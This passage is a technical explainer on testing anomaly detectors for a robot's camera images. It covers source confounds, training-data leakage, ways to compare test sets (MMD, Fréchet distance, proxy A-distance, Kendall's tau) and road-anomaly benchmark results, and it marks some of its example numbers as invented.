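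In one example, researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still recognized the ostrich, but the picture's rank against the new-class images moved towards the unusual end, falling by 38% under the detector ViM and 40% under ReAct. Photographers and robots frame objects at very different distances, so the same effect could easily make a web photograph score as more unusual.

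Many newer detectors start from a visual encoder, a network that summarizes an image as a list of numbers. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders for traces of the camera and of image processing. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used each picture as a query to search for its twin. Some encoders found the twin almost every time when the other pictures came from the twin's type of camera. When the other pictures came from the query's type of camera instead, one of these encoders succeeded less than 85% of the time. In the failed searches, it rated a picture of a different subject from the same type of camera as more similar to the query than the twin was.

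The effect was strongest in encoders trained to match images with text, such as CLIP, and generally weakest in those trained on images alone with heavy cropping and color changes. How much an image's source matters will therefore depend on the robot's encoder, but every group of encoders showed the traces.

### A two-by-two control

The first test had only ordinary frames from the robot and unusual photographs from the web, so source and content changed together. To separate their effects, the evaluator can add web photographs of tidy office corridors and unusual frames from the robot's own camera. The results in this table are invented. Each AUROC compares one group with the robot's ordinary frames.

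| | Robot's camera | Public photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corridor | 0.50 (same kind of image) | 0.97 |
| Unusual content | 0.62 | 0.98 |

The detector ranks a public photograph of a tidy corridor, with nothing unusual in it, as more novel than an ordinary robot frame 97% of the time. It does the same for robot frames showing a real ladder or puddle only 62% of the time. Almost all of the 0.98 score in the first test could therefore reflect where the images came from rather than their novelty.

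We can estimate how much the dogs and ladders added. If the scores in every group follow bell curves of the same width, we can turn each AUROC into a distance with

*z* = Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. These distances can be subtracted. The harmless photographs are 1.88 from the robot's ordinary frames and the unusual photographs are 2.05, so the two groups of photographs are only 0.17 apart. Converting back gives

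Φ(0.17) ≈ 0.57.

Given one photograph of a dog and one of a tidy corridor, the detector would rate the dog as more unusual only 57% of the time. The evaluator has both groups of photographs, so it is better to calculate this AUROC directly, without assuming that the scores follow bell curves.

As with night images, researchers disagree about whether the tidy corridor photographs are out of distribution. Zhang and colleagues would treat them as normal, and call a test that includes such images "full-spectrum" detection. The control works under either view. The robot will never receive a stranger's corridor photograph, but if the detector reacts to one as strongly as to a photograph of a dog, the original test gave no information about dogs.

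When *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* added such images to the normal side of its tests, earlier methods that had looked nearly perfect did much worse. Likewise, if half of the normal images were public corridor photographs, the invented detector's AUROC on the public anomalies would fall from 0.98 to about 0.78, the average of 0.98 and 0.57.

If the harmless photographs had instead scored 0.55, the source would explain little of the 0.98. The robot's own anomalies might be harder to see than the public ones, for instance because they were screws and the public ones were dogs. The evaluator can rule this out by putting the same kinds of objects, at similar sizes, in both groups of unusual images.

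The evaluator can also find out, perhaps in an afternoon, which part of the source matters. Phone pictures of the robot's own corridor, with and without a ladder, change the camera and viewpoint but not the building. Frames from the robot in a different building change only the building. If phone pictures without the ladder score 0.95 and frames from the other building score 0.55, the high score comes from the camera and viewpoint. Holding the phone 22.5 cm above the floor would then show how much of that comes from the viewpoint.

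*Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a simpler check, which Model and Shamir used in 2015. They cut a small patch of background from each image in several object recognition datasets, choosing patches that looked blank and contained no part of the object. If software can still classify the patches correctly, the dataset contains cues other than the objects. The robot's evaluator could run the same check on patches of bare wall from the photographs and the frames. A detector that separates the two sets is responding to paint, light or the camera, since the patches contain no dogs or ladders.

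### New to the robot but familiar to the model

A photograph can also be less novel than it seems. If an encoder was trained on web images, its training data may include the public test images or many similar ones. The encoder inside the corridor robot's detector has processed many pictures of dogs, even though the robot itself may never have encountered one.

Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched for public test images in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web images that developers use to train models like CLIP. They found exact or near-exact copies of 10.7% of the test images in OpenImages and 4.6% of those in each of COCO and ImageNet. The true shares may be higher, because the researchers set their matching threshold to avoid false matches. OpenImages and COCO supply the unknown objects in the usual test for driving detectors.

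An older CLIP-type model trained on LAION correctly classified 68% of the ImageNet pictures that had nearly identical copies in its training data, compared with 55% of a random sample of the same size. The model may have memorized the copied pictures, but pictures that spread around the web may also be clearer or more typical than average.

A second experiment is more convincing. ImageNet's training and validation sets share 789 identical images, 778 of which have a different label in each set. On those 778, two standard classifiers gave the validation label only about 30% of the time, compared with more than 80% on the whole validation set. Some of the images are probably ambiguous, since they received two labels. But a classifier choosing evenly between two reasonable labels would give the validation label about half the time, so the 30% figure suggests that the classifiers had memorized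 the training labels.

Removing copies of test images from an encoder's training data doesn't remove images that look like them. *DINOv2* (2023), which trained an image encoder without labels, deleted web images that were too similar to the datasets planned for testing. It then searched the remaining images for ones that broadly resembled many of the same datasets, so that the encoder would cover those subjects well. The search used 1,880 pictures from Textures, one of OpenOOD's far sets, to retrieve a million more. It also retrieved a million images each for Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, which supply the streets and the pasted objects in Fishyscapes Static.

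Developers still retrieve training images by their similarity to public datasets. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a collection of about 161 million images, five-sixths of which its creators retrieved this way, using datasets that included Cityscapes, Pascal VOC and ImageNet. The training set for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, has about 1.7 billion images. An everyday object is unlikely to be missing from a collection of that size.

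*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this exposure can distort results in two ways. A model may treat a new object as a known class because of something it learned from the web. And if a method gives the model names of things that don't belong, the model may recognize the test objects by name, which inflates the score. The survey recommends more specialized test images, such as tissue samples or satellite pictures. These may be less familiar to the encoder, but for a robot they would make the source problem worse, since a satellite picture looks even less like a corridor than a web photograph does.

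Training an encoder on web images also helps the deployed robot. If a dog walks into the building, an encoder that represents dogs well should help the detector notice it. Scores on public images become misleading when the objects in the test are more common on the web than the ones the robot will meet. The encoder was probably trained on far more images of dogs than of torn carpet underlay or brackets that have fallen off the robot. If the detector catches 95% of the dogs, ladders and suitcases but only 60% of the brackets and underlay, the average will depend mostly on the mix of objects in the test. The evaluator can report scores for common and obscure objects separately.

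If a model's training data is open, the evaluator can also search it for the test images and discard any that appear there. Many developers keep their data private, so the safest test images are ones the evaluator took recently and never put online. If those images show ordinary dogs, their content is still familiar even though the files are new.

### A minimum test

Mantegazza and colleagues object that images from other datasets are a poor stand-in for realistic anomalies. That is fair for a few screws on the floor, but less so for a broken camera, which may produce a black image or one with the wrong colors. The detector then has to flag the image for looking unlike the robot's usual images, regardless of what it shows.

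Detectors can fail even on images that look nothing like real photographs. Alongside NINCO, their set of hand-checked photographs, Bitterwolf and colleagues built a set of such images, synthetic "unit tests" that probe for specific weaknesses, including some that might matter if a camera fails. Surprisingly many detectors had trouble with them, particularly methods that did well on natural photographs.

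Public images also show things the robot's makers would not have thought of or could not have staged. In minutes, a web search can find photos of burnt-out offices, collapsed ceilings and escaped farm animals, taken by people who knew nothing about the detector.

A failure on such images is informative because the source should have made them easy to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98% of detectors that work well in the corridor pass a public-image test, and that 90% of those that work badly there also pass, thanks to the source. An evaluator who starts out thinking a detector has a 50% chance of being good should raise that only slightly after a pass, to

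0.98 / (0.98 + 0.90) ≈ 52%.

After a failure, the chance drops to

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 17%.

Once the evaluator has removed pictures containing known classes, it makes sense to test the detector on the public images first. This may take a day, and if the detector misses a burning office, it isn't worth spending weeks staging puddles for further tests until someone has fixed it.

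## How can two test sets be compared?

Suppose the corridor robot's evaluator has a small set of hazard images gathered during deployment and wants to do most future testing on images that are easier to obtain. The evaluator could use web photographs of hazards or the robot's own frames with hazards pasted in. Several methods can help the evaluator choose between them, but they measure different things.

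| Method | Question it answers | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in feature space | How far apart are the images? | Unlabeled images and an encoder |
| Classifier test | How easily can a program tell which set an image came from? | Unlabeled images and an encoder |
| Diversity and correlation shift | What kind of difference is it? | Images with the same labels in both sets |
| Rank correlation | Do both sets put detectors in the same order? | Several detectors, scored on both sets |
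| Predictive validity | Can scores on one set forecast scores on the other? | Scores on both sets, some of them held out to check the forecast |

### Distances between images

An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, so each test set becomes a set of points. The evaluator can then measure how far apart the two sets of points are. Comparing hazards with hazards and ordinary frames with ordinary frames works best, because otherwise a test set with more hazards would look different for that reason alone.

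The simplest measure is the mean cosine similarity. For two lists of features *x* and *y*,

cos(*x*, *y*) = *x*·*y* / (|*x*| |*y*|).

This is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The evaluator averages it over all pairs with one image from each set. (The similarity behind Montoya and colleagues' "farther" label was a cosine similarity, between features from CLIP.)

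Average cosine similarity can mislead when a set is varied. Suppose the feature vectors of all the web photographs point in one direction, while half of the deployment images have vectors 60° to the left of it and the other half 60° to the right. Every web photograph then has a similarity of 0.5 to every deployment image. Two deployment images have a similarity of 1 if they are on the same side and −0.5 if they are not, which averages 0.25. By this measure, the web photographs resemble the deployment images more than the deployment images resemble each other.

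Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) corrects for this by including the similarity within each set:

MMD² = mean *k*(*x*, *x′*) + mean *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × mean *k*(*x*, *y*).

Here *x* and *x′* are two images from one set, *y* and *y′* are two from the other, and *k* measures similarity. With cosine similarity as *k*, the example gives 0.25 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.25, whereas two halves of the deployment set would give 0. Researchers more often use *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−|*x* − *y*|² / 2σ²), which also detects differences in the clouds' shapes. The evaluator must choose σ, which sets how close two images must be to count as similar. If σ is far too small or far too large, nearly all pairs get the same similarity and the distance shrinks towards zero.

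The Fréchet distance compares the clouds' averages and spreads:

*d*² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where μ is a set's mean feature list, Σ is its covariance matrix, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. For a single feature, this reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², with σ now the standard deviation. If the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in one set, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 in the other, *d*² is 9 + 1 = 10. Papers usually report *d*² and call it the Fréchet distance.

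This formula treats each cloud as bell-shaped. A set with two separate clumps, such as images of corridors and images of stairwells, can be at distance zero from a set with a single clump if their means and covariances match. Estimating the Fréchet distance also takes many images. An encoder with 768 features has a covariance matrix with 295,296 distinct entries, and a few hundred frames from a handful of encounters are too few to estimate them well.

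The choice of encoder can affect a comparison more than the choice of distance formula. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) ranked text generators, not image generators, using five encoders and four distances, including MMD and Fréchet distance. With the same encoder, the four distances gave nearly the same ranking (average rank correlation 0.97). Changing the encoder substantially changed the ranks of several generators.

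In image work, *GPIC* (2026) found that the scale of the Fréchet distance changes with the size of the DINOv2 encoder, although encoders of different sizes gave broadly consistent evaluations. *HistoFID* (2026) found sharper differences on microscope images of tissue, where some encoders responded strongly to a change of scanner or stain and others were nearly insensitive to it. It recommends using sensitive encoders to detect such changes, and dividing each distance by the encoder's own floor before comparing encoders.

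For the corridor robot, this floor could be the distance between two halves of the deployment recordings, with each encounter kept entirely in one half. If the halves are 4 apart and the web photographs are 40 from the deployment set, the ratio is 10. The evaluator should include the tested detector's encoder, because a difference that doesn't change that encoder's features cannot affect the detector's scores.

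### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

Another approach is to see whether a simple program can learn which set an image came from. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) describes the usual procedure:

1. Label the features of every image in one set 1 and those in the other set 0.
2. Train a linear classifier on part of this combined collection.
3. Measure its error rate, *e*, on the rest.
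4. Calculate the proxy A-distance, 2(1 − 2*e*).

A classifier that can only guess has an error rate of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0, and a perfect one gives 2. If the classifier is wrong on 2% of images when separating the deployment hazards from the web photographs, the distance is 2(1 − 0.04) = 1.92. If it is wrong on 35% when the edited frames replace the web photographs, the distance is 0.6.

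The formula assumes that the two sets are the same size. With 9,000 web photographs and 1,000 deployment images, a classifier that labels every image "web" has an error rate of 10%, which would give a distance of 1.6 even though it has learned nothing. Averaging the error rates of the two sets, here 0% and 100%, gives 50% and therefore the correct distance of 0. The evaluator should also keep all images from an encounter on the same side of the training split, as when testing a detector.

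The result also depends on the features. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) notes that longer feature lists tend to make the sets easier to separate, so in one comparison it used 100 features for both networks.

A more serious limitation is that the distance cannot exceed 2. Liu and He showed that networks can tell even large web collections apart, so most public-image sets will probably be close to 2 from a robot's recordings. If one web collection scores 1.92 and another 1.98, the difference is little help in deciding which would be the better test. The evaluator can still use the classifier as a diagnostic, because the images it classifies most confidently may reveal a difference between the sets that is easy to remove, such as a black border or a different image shape.

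### Why a small distance is not a guarantee

The proxy A-distance comes from a theorem about how much a classifier's error can grow when its images change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for classifiers with two possible answers, such as "person" and "no person". In their bound, *S* is the source, where the error is known, and *T* is the target:

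error on *T* ≤ error on *S* + ½*d*(*S*, *T*) + λ.

The term *d* measures the largest difference between *S* and *T* in how often two classifiers from the chosen family disagree. The term λ is the lowest total error that a single classifier from the family can achieve on the two sets. A further term accounts for the limited number of images.

Suppose the robot's person classifier is wrong on 5% of the web photographs. If we use the proxy A-distance for *d*, its error on deployment images is at most 5% + 96% + λ. This limit is uninformative because it is at least 101%, and an error rate cannot exceed 100%. For the edited frames, the limit is 5% + 30% + λ. Even that is probably too low, because the theorem's *d* is defined over pairs of classifiers and is at least as large as the distance measured with a single linear classifier.

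For a linear classifier on 768 features, with 10,000 images in each set and 95% confidence, the term for limited data adds about 4.9, or 490 percentage points. With a million images in each set, it still adds about 60 points.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes that the bound is loose whenever a classifier easily separates the sets. One reason is that the bound covers every classifier in the family, including any that fail on exactly the images that differ. An evaluator cares about only one model, and nobody designed it to fail on these images.

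A distance of zero would not be enough either, because λ may be large, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out. The patrol robot has to report an open door that the delivery robot should ignore, so their test sets could contain identical images but label open doors differently. If 30% of the images show an open door, any classifier will get each of those images wrong in one of the two sets. λ is then at least 0.30, and comparing the images alone would not reveal this.

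In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) tighten the bound by considering a single model. They train a second classifier, the "critic", to agree with the model on source images and disagree with it as often as possible on target images. They assume that the model's error rate rises no more from source to target than its rate of disagreement with the critic does. If the model is wrong on 5% of source images, and the critic disagrees with it 20 percentage points more often on target images than on source images, the model's target error is at most 25%, plus a margin for limited data.

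Across 11 image datasets, the main version of this bound held for 99% of the shifts tested when training had not deliberately made the source and target features look alike, but for only 75% when it had. In the first case, its estimates were cautious and were off by 15 points on average. ATC, a method that estimates accuracy from the model's confidence, was off by only 7 points but underestimated the error 70% of the time.

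The margin is a problem in robot perception because it grows as the number of independent samples falls. At 99% confidence, it is about 11 points with 1,000 independent images in each set, and about 44 points with 60 independent encounters in each set, counting each encounter once.

### Different kinds of difference

A distance between two test sets measures how much they differ, but not how. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of difference for general image classification. In a diversity shift, one set has features that the other lacks, such as night lighting. In a correlation shift, the same features appear in both sets but occur with different labels.

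Let *z* be a feature that does not determine the right label, such as lighting or floor covering, and let *p* and *q* be the probabilities in the two sets. The definitions are

*D*_div = ½ ∫ |*p*(*z*) − *q*(*z*)| d*z*, over values of *z* found in only one set, and

*D*_cor = ½ ∫ √(*p*(*z*)*q*(*z*)) Σ*_y* |*p*(*y* | *z*) − *q*(*y* | *z*)| d*z*, over values found in both.

Diversity shift and correlation shift each range from 0 to 1. If one set has only daytime images and the other has 30% night images, the diversity shift is half of 0.3, or 0.15. For correlation shift, suppose every image shows either a chair or a person, and half of each set is on carpet and half on tile. In the first set, 90% of the images on carpet show chairs and 90% of those on tile show people. In the second set, the chairs and people are swapped. The diversity shift is 0 because both sets have both floors, but the correlation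 shift is 0.8. A model that has learned to answer "chair" whenever it detects carpet would do well on the first set and very badly on the second.

Ordinary distances between datasets can be small even when the correlation between a feature and the label has changed. Ye and colleagues tested such distances on handwritten digits colored red or green. When they nearly reversed the link between color and digit, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) was only 0.01, while their estimate of the correlation shift was 0.67. When they made the test digits blue instead, the MMD was 1.00 and the estimated diversity shift was 0.93.

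An evaluator can estimate the two shifts by training a network to predict which set an image and its label came from, then checking which of the network's features occur in only one set and which occur in both. This requires both sets to use the same labels, so the method can't handle a ladder that has no label in the training set. When comparing tests of an OOD detector, however, an evaluator could use "normal" and "anomalous" as the labels.

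The kind of shift affects which methods work. Ye and colleagues tested 15 training methods designed for unfamiliar data, and none consistently beat ordinary training on both kinds of dataset. They also warn that the size of a shift does not measure its difficulty. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) cut connected regions out of 40 tabular training sets and tested on those regions. Their model lost less accuracy than a popular alternative, but they limit this claim to diversity shift, the only kind they tested.

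If the evaluator has recorded the conditions of each video, a much simpler calculation can reveal a correlation. *Change is Hard* (2023) measures how closely an attribute *A* is tied to the label *Y* with the normalized mutual information,

2*I*(*A*; *Y*) / (*H*(*A*) + *H*(*Y*)),

where *H* is entropy and *I* is the information that each gives about the other. The result is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. Suppose 40 of 50 hazard videos are dim, but only 10 of 50 ordinary ones are. The value is then 0.28. If it is 0 in the web collection, a detector that reacts to dimness will have an advantage on the deployment set that it lacks on the web set.

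### Do both sets rank the detectors alike?

An evaluator who wants to pick the best detector may not care how the images differ, as long as both sets put the detectors in the same order. Suppose the order is A, B, C, D, E on the deployment set and B, A, C, E, D on the web photographs. Five detectors form ten pairs. Eight pairs have the same order on both sets, and two (A with B, and D with E) do not. Kendall's tau is the difference between these counts, divided by the number of pairs:

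τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6.

A value of 1 means identical orders, −1 means opposite orders, and unrelated orders average 0.

This result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because five detectors can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those agree with the deployment order at least this well. If the web photographs ranked the detectors at random, they would do as well 12% of the time. With five detectors, only a tau of at least 0.8 would be unusual by the common 5% standard. With ten, chance would produce a tau of at least 0.6 less than 1% of the time.

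Many papers use Spearman's rank correlation instead:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a detector's two ranks and *n* is the number of detectors. In the example, four detectors move by one place, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The same two orders therefore have a tau of 0.6 and a Spearman correlation of 0.8, and readers should not compare one type of figure with the other.

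Neither measure accounts for the size of the gaps between scores. An evaluator relying on the web photographs would choose B over A. This mistake matters little if B and A have AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86 on the deployment set, but it is serious if they have 0.70 and 0.90. The loss in deployment score from choosing B is therefore worth reporting alongside tau.

Noise can also reorder detectors that are nearly equal, especially with few encounters. The evaluator can measure this effect by splitting the deployment set in half by encounter, ranking the detectors on each half, and comparing the two rankings. If these agree only at a tau of 0.6, a tau of 0.6 between the web photographs and the deployment set is about the best the evaluator could expect to measure with this much deployment data.

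The choice of detectors also affects Kendall's tau. Adding two that barely work would probably raise it, since they would rank last on almost any test set, but the higher value wouldn't help anyone choose among the good detectors.

### Forecasting scores on the robot

Two test sets can rank detectors identically while giving very different scores. For example, every detector might score above 0.95 on web photographs and below 0.70 in the corridor. If the evaluator has to tell a customer how many hazards the robot will miss, results on the web photographs must predict the detectors' scores in the corridor as well as their ranking.

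In psychology, a test's predictive validity is how well it predicts a later outcome, such as how well an entrance exam predicts grades. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes predictive validity as a standard for software agents built on language models, and defines it as the correlation between ranks on known tasks and ranks on held-out tasks. In one competition, the correlation between the public and hidden rankings was 0.69 for 20 teams on a planning task, although their average score fell by 11.3 points. On another task, with 13 teams, the correlation was −0.13, with a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45, which is too wide to distinguish a moderate relationship from none.

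For the robot, the evaluator could score ten detectors on the web photographs and in two buildings, fit a line that predicts building scores from web scores, and use it to predict scores in a third building. A simple guess, such as each detector's average score in the first two buildings, is a sensible baseline for these predictions. If the guess is off by 0.08 AUROC on average in the third building and the line is off by 0.03, the web photographs improve the predictions, but if both are off by 0.08, the photographs add nothing.

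Distances between image sets seem useful for predicting a classifier's accuracy, and early results were promising. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) found that accuracy tends to fall as the Fréchet distance between the test images and the training images grows. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tested how far this holds. They used digital corruptions to learn how distance relates to lost accuracy in ImageNet classifiers, and then predicted accuracy on other test sets.

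On new kinds of digital corruption, accuracy predictions from the Fréchet distance had an average error of 4 percentage points, compared with 33 points for assuming no loss of accuracy. The distances did much worse on natural shifts, such as video frames and sketches. MMD was off by 10 points, while using the classifier's average confidence as the predicted accuracy was off by 9. The proxy A-distance was hardly better than assuming no loss, which was off by 23 points.

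The best predictor, the change in average confidence between the ordinary and the new images, was off by 5 points. It was off by 39 points on images that other researchers had selected because a classifier got them wrong.

Methods that estimate accuracy from a model's confidence need no labels from the new place, which suits a robot that records thousands of frames a day. But Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) point out in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* that these methods usually overestimate accuracy on natural shifts. The two researchers propose counting every image that is too far from the training images as an error and using confidence only for the others. If 200 of 1,000 night frames are too far away and the estimated accuracy on the other 800 is 90%, the overall estimate is 72%.

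Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of such methods in *ODP-Bench*. They applied ten methods to 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets, 27 of images and two of text. For each dataset, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' predicted scores and their true accuracy. The table gives results for two of the better methods. ATC sets a confidence threshold so that the share of ordinary images above it equals the model's accuracy on those images. Its predicted accuracy on new images is the share of them above the same threshold. "Agreement" bases its prediction on how often different models give the same answer.

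| Test images | ATC | Agreement | Methods above 0.7, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital corruptions (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| New backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Unusual viewpoints (ObjectNet) | 0.79 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places (TerraInc) | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Birds on the wrong background (Waterbirds) | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
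| Chest X-rays of a hard subgroup (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

None of these datasets comes from a robot. The wildlife cameras are probably the closest match for a robot that moves to a new building, since the surroundings change but the task stays the same. No method reached 0.7 on either wildlife-camera dataset. All of the tests involve predicting a classifier's accuracy, so they don't directly show how well the methods would predict an OOD detector's AUROC.

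The failures at the bottom of the table involve correlation shift. In Waterbirds, the models learn to associate waterbirds with water and are then tested on waterbirds on land. A model that relies on the background can be confident when it is wrong, so its confidence doesn't help detect the error. The methods still worked on PACS, a collection of pictures in four styles, when the researchers tested one class at a time, without such a misleading association.

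*ODP-Bench* also shows why an evaluator should plot predictions before trusting a single statistic. One method had an *R*² (the share of variation that a straight line explains) of 0.91 but a rank correlation of only 0.48, because a few very bad models produced most of the fit. Another had an *R*² of 0.88 even though its predictions ranked the models in almost exactly the reverse order.

### When the measures disagree

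The distance between two sets of hazards does not necessarily show how much they differ in difficulty for a detector. Suppose a single feature describes every image. Ordinary frames cluster around 0, deployment hazards are near 3, and the detector's score is the distance from 0. Web photographs near −3 and web photographs near 9 are both about 6 away from the deployment hazards, but the first group is as easy to detect as the deployment hazards, while the second is much easier. A different encoder could also place all of these images differently.

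The opposite can also happen, with a nearby set giving poor guidance. Suppose the evaluator gets these results for the two candidates.

| Candidate | Proxy A-distance to the deployment hazards | Kendall's tau with five detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Web photographs | 1.92 | 0.6 |
| Edited frames | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The edited frames are much closer to the real hazards than the web photographs are, but they rank the detectors less accurately. A pasted ladder covers a small part of the frame and the rest is real corridor, so the distance can be small even if the pasting is crude. But a detector trained on pasted objects may respond to the ladder's outline and move up the ranking. The web photographs come from different cameras and viewpoints, but if this raises every detector's score by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same.

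An evaluator choosing a detector should therefore give more weight to tau than to the distance. But five detectors are too few for a firm conclusion, because a random order would reach a tau of at least 0.2 about 41% of the time and at least 0.6 about 12%. Scoring another five detectors on all three sets would require no new images.

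## Do results on one kind of test set predict results on another?

Road scenes provide the most direct evidence, because researchers have scored the same detectors on pasted objects, web photographs and real obstacles on real roads. The detectors all learned what is normal from Cityscapes. The real obstacles are the closest to a test set gathered in deployment, although researchers did not record them at the site where a particular vehicle would operate.

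### Pasted objects and real debris

*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* reports the average precision (AP) of eleven detectors, some of them variants of one another, on the pasted objects in its Static and Web sets and the real debris in Lost and Found. The table shows Kendall's tau calculated from those results.

| Test sets compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Static and Web, March 2019 | 0.78 |
| Static and Web, June 2019 | 0.42 |
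| Static and real debris | 0.42 |
| Web, March 2019, and real debris | 0.35 |
| Web, June 2019, and real debris | 0.64 |

Random orders of eleven detectors reach a tau of 0.42 only about 4% of the time, so Static probably carries some information about real debris, but it is a poor guide to which detector is best. The top detector on Static, a density detector, has an AP of 62% there but only 4% on the debris. Dirichlet DeepLab, which tries to separate unfamiliar input from merely ambiguous input, ranks seventh on Static but first on the debris, with an AP of 34%.

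Results on Static would, however, have been a good guide for an evaluator who had to catch nearly all the anomalous pixels. At a threshold that catches 95% of them, the best detector on Static falsely flags 13% of the normal pixels there and 24% on the real debris, where the best result is 22%. Dirichlet DeepLab, the best detector of real debris by the other measure, flags 47%, the worst result of the ten detectors that have one.

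More realistic pasting seems to have made the Web set better at predicting how detectors rank on real debris. The agreement between the two rankings rose from 0.35 to 0.64 when Fishyscapes improved the blending. Three density detectors fell from the top three places on the Web set to the middle, roughly where they rank on the debris. But only 8 of the 55 pairs of detectors account for the improvement, and the pasted objects changed at the same time.

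The ranking of newer detectors can also reverse between pasted and real objects. When de Jorge and colleagues trained RPL and RbA with pasted outliers, RPL did much better than RbA on Static but much worse on the real debris.

### Web photographs and real obstacles

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* tested ten detectors on four sets of real images. Its own RoadAnomaly21 set contains web photographs of 26 kinds of anomaly. Its RoadObstacle21 set shows objects such as tree stumps and stuffed toys on roads, mostly in photographs taken by the benchmark's creators. The other two sets come from Lost and Found. One is the Fishyscapes validation set, which covers the whole scene, and the other covers only the road and the objects on it. The table gives Kendall's tau for each pair of sets, with detectors ranked by area under the precision-recall curve.

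| | RoadAnomaly21 (web) | RoadObstacle21 | Lost and Found, whole scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.47 | | |
| Lost and Found, whole scene | 0.24 | 0.42 | |
| Lost and Found, road only | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The order of results on the web photographs agrees with the order on the road-only version of Lost and Found at 0.60, and with the order on the other version at 0.24, a level that random orders reach about one time in five. The two versions agree with each other at only 0.56, even though both come from the same recordings around Stuttgart. By that standard, 0.60 is as high as anyone could expect.

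Much of this agreement comes from two detectors, SynBoost and maximized entropy, which take the top two places on all four sets. An evaluator could have found these two with any of the sets. Both were trained with examples of unusual objects. Among the other eight detectors, the web photographs' agreement is 0.14 with RoadObstacle21 and −0.14 with the whole-scene version of Lost and Found, so the photographs are almost no help in choosing among those eight.

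The sets also differ in the share of pixels that anomalies cover, which is 13.8% in RoadAnomaly21 and 0.23% in the whole-scene Lost and Found images. AP depends on this share, so the raw AP scores are not comparable. The share doesn't explain the changes in ranking, because FPR95 doesn't depend on it and still gives a tau of only 0.20 for the same two sets. Object size may still matter, since Hölle and colleagues warn that detectors that classify whole regions of an image can miss small unknown objects.

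Test sets also differ in how unfamiliar their surroundings are, which can greatly affect a detector's results. *RbA* (2022), which introduced the detector of that name, notes that both RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 look very different from Cityscapes. The Mahalanobis detector has the lowest false positive rate of the ten on the whole-scene debris images, 8.7%, but comes ninth on the web photographs, with 87%. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* explains that such detectors rely on statistics of Cityscapes images, so a change of scenery disrupts them.

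In the corridor example, the unfamiliar look of web photographs made them too easy to detect, because every normal image came from the robot. Here, each web photograph contains both normal and anomalous pixels, so the unfamiliar look raises the anomaly scores of the normal pixels, which makes the test harder.

Test sets photographed on real roads also have this problem. Lost and Found and RoadObstacle21 both show small objects on a road, but a density detector scored 62% on the road-only version of Lost and Found and 0.8% on RoadObstacle21, which includes dirty roads, snow and night scenes. A test in one building could be equally misleading about how a robot will perform in the next.

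Scores have risen a lot since these comparisons. HyperAI's *Anomaly Detection On Road Anomaly*, a leaderboard for the smaller web collection that preceded RoadAnomaly21, lists SynBoost with an AP of 42% and RbA with 90%. On real debris, RbA scored up to 79% in de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, while SynBoost scored 65% in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. The large improvement on web photographs apparently carried over to real debris. Small differences are less trustworthy. RbA leads DOoD, another recent detector, by only 1.2 points on the leaderboard, which is very little to base a choice on.

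### When the normal images change

If the corridor robot's makers install whichever detector leads a public benchmark, they are assuming that its rank will hold when the normal images change from ImageNet photographs to corridor frames. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested that assumption with seven detectors, 17 ID datasets and three vision-language models. The detectors are "zero-shot", meaning that they work from the names of the known classes and don't need a new network trained for each dataset.

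Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset, meaning that it missed more than 80% of the unusual images there when set to accept 95% of the normal ones. In 7 of 13 settings, changing only the vision-language model changed which detector performed best among five of them.

The table gives FPR95 for four detectors when the model is CLIP. Lower is better.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-100 | MNIST (digits) |
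|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 46% | 89% | 69% |
| MCM | 60% | 82% | 31% |
| MaxLogit | 73% | 62% | 24% |
| Mahalanobis | 97% | 38% | 0.2% |

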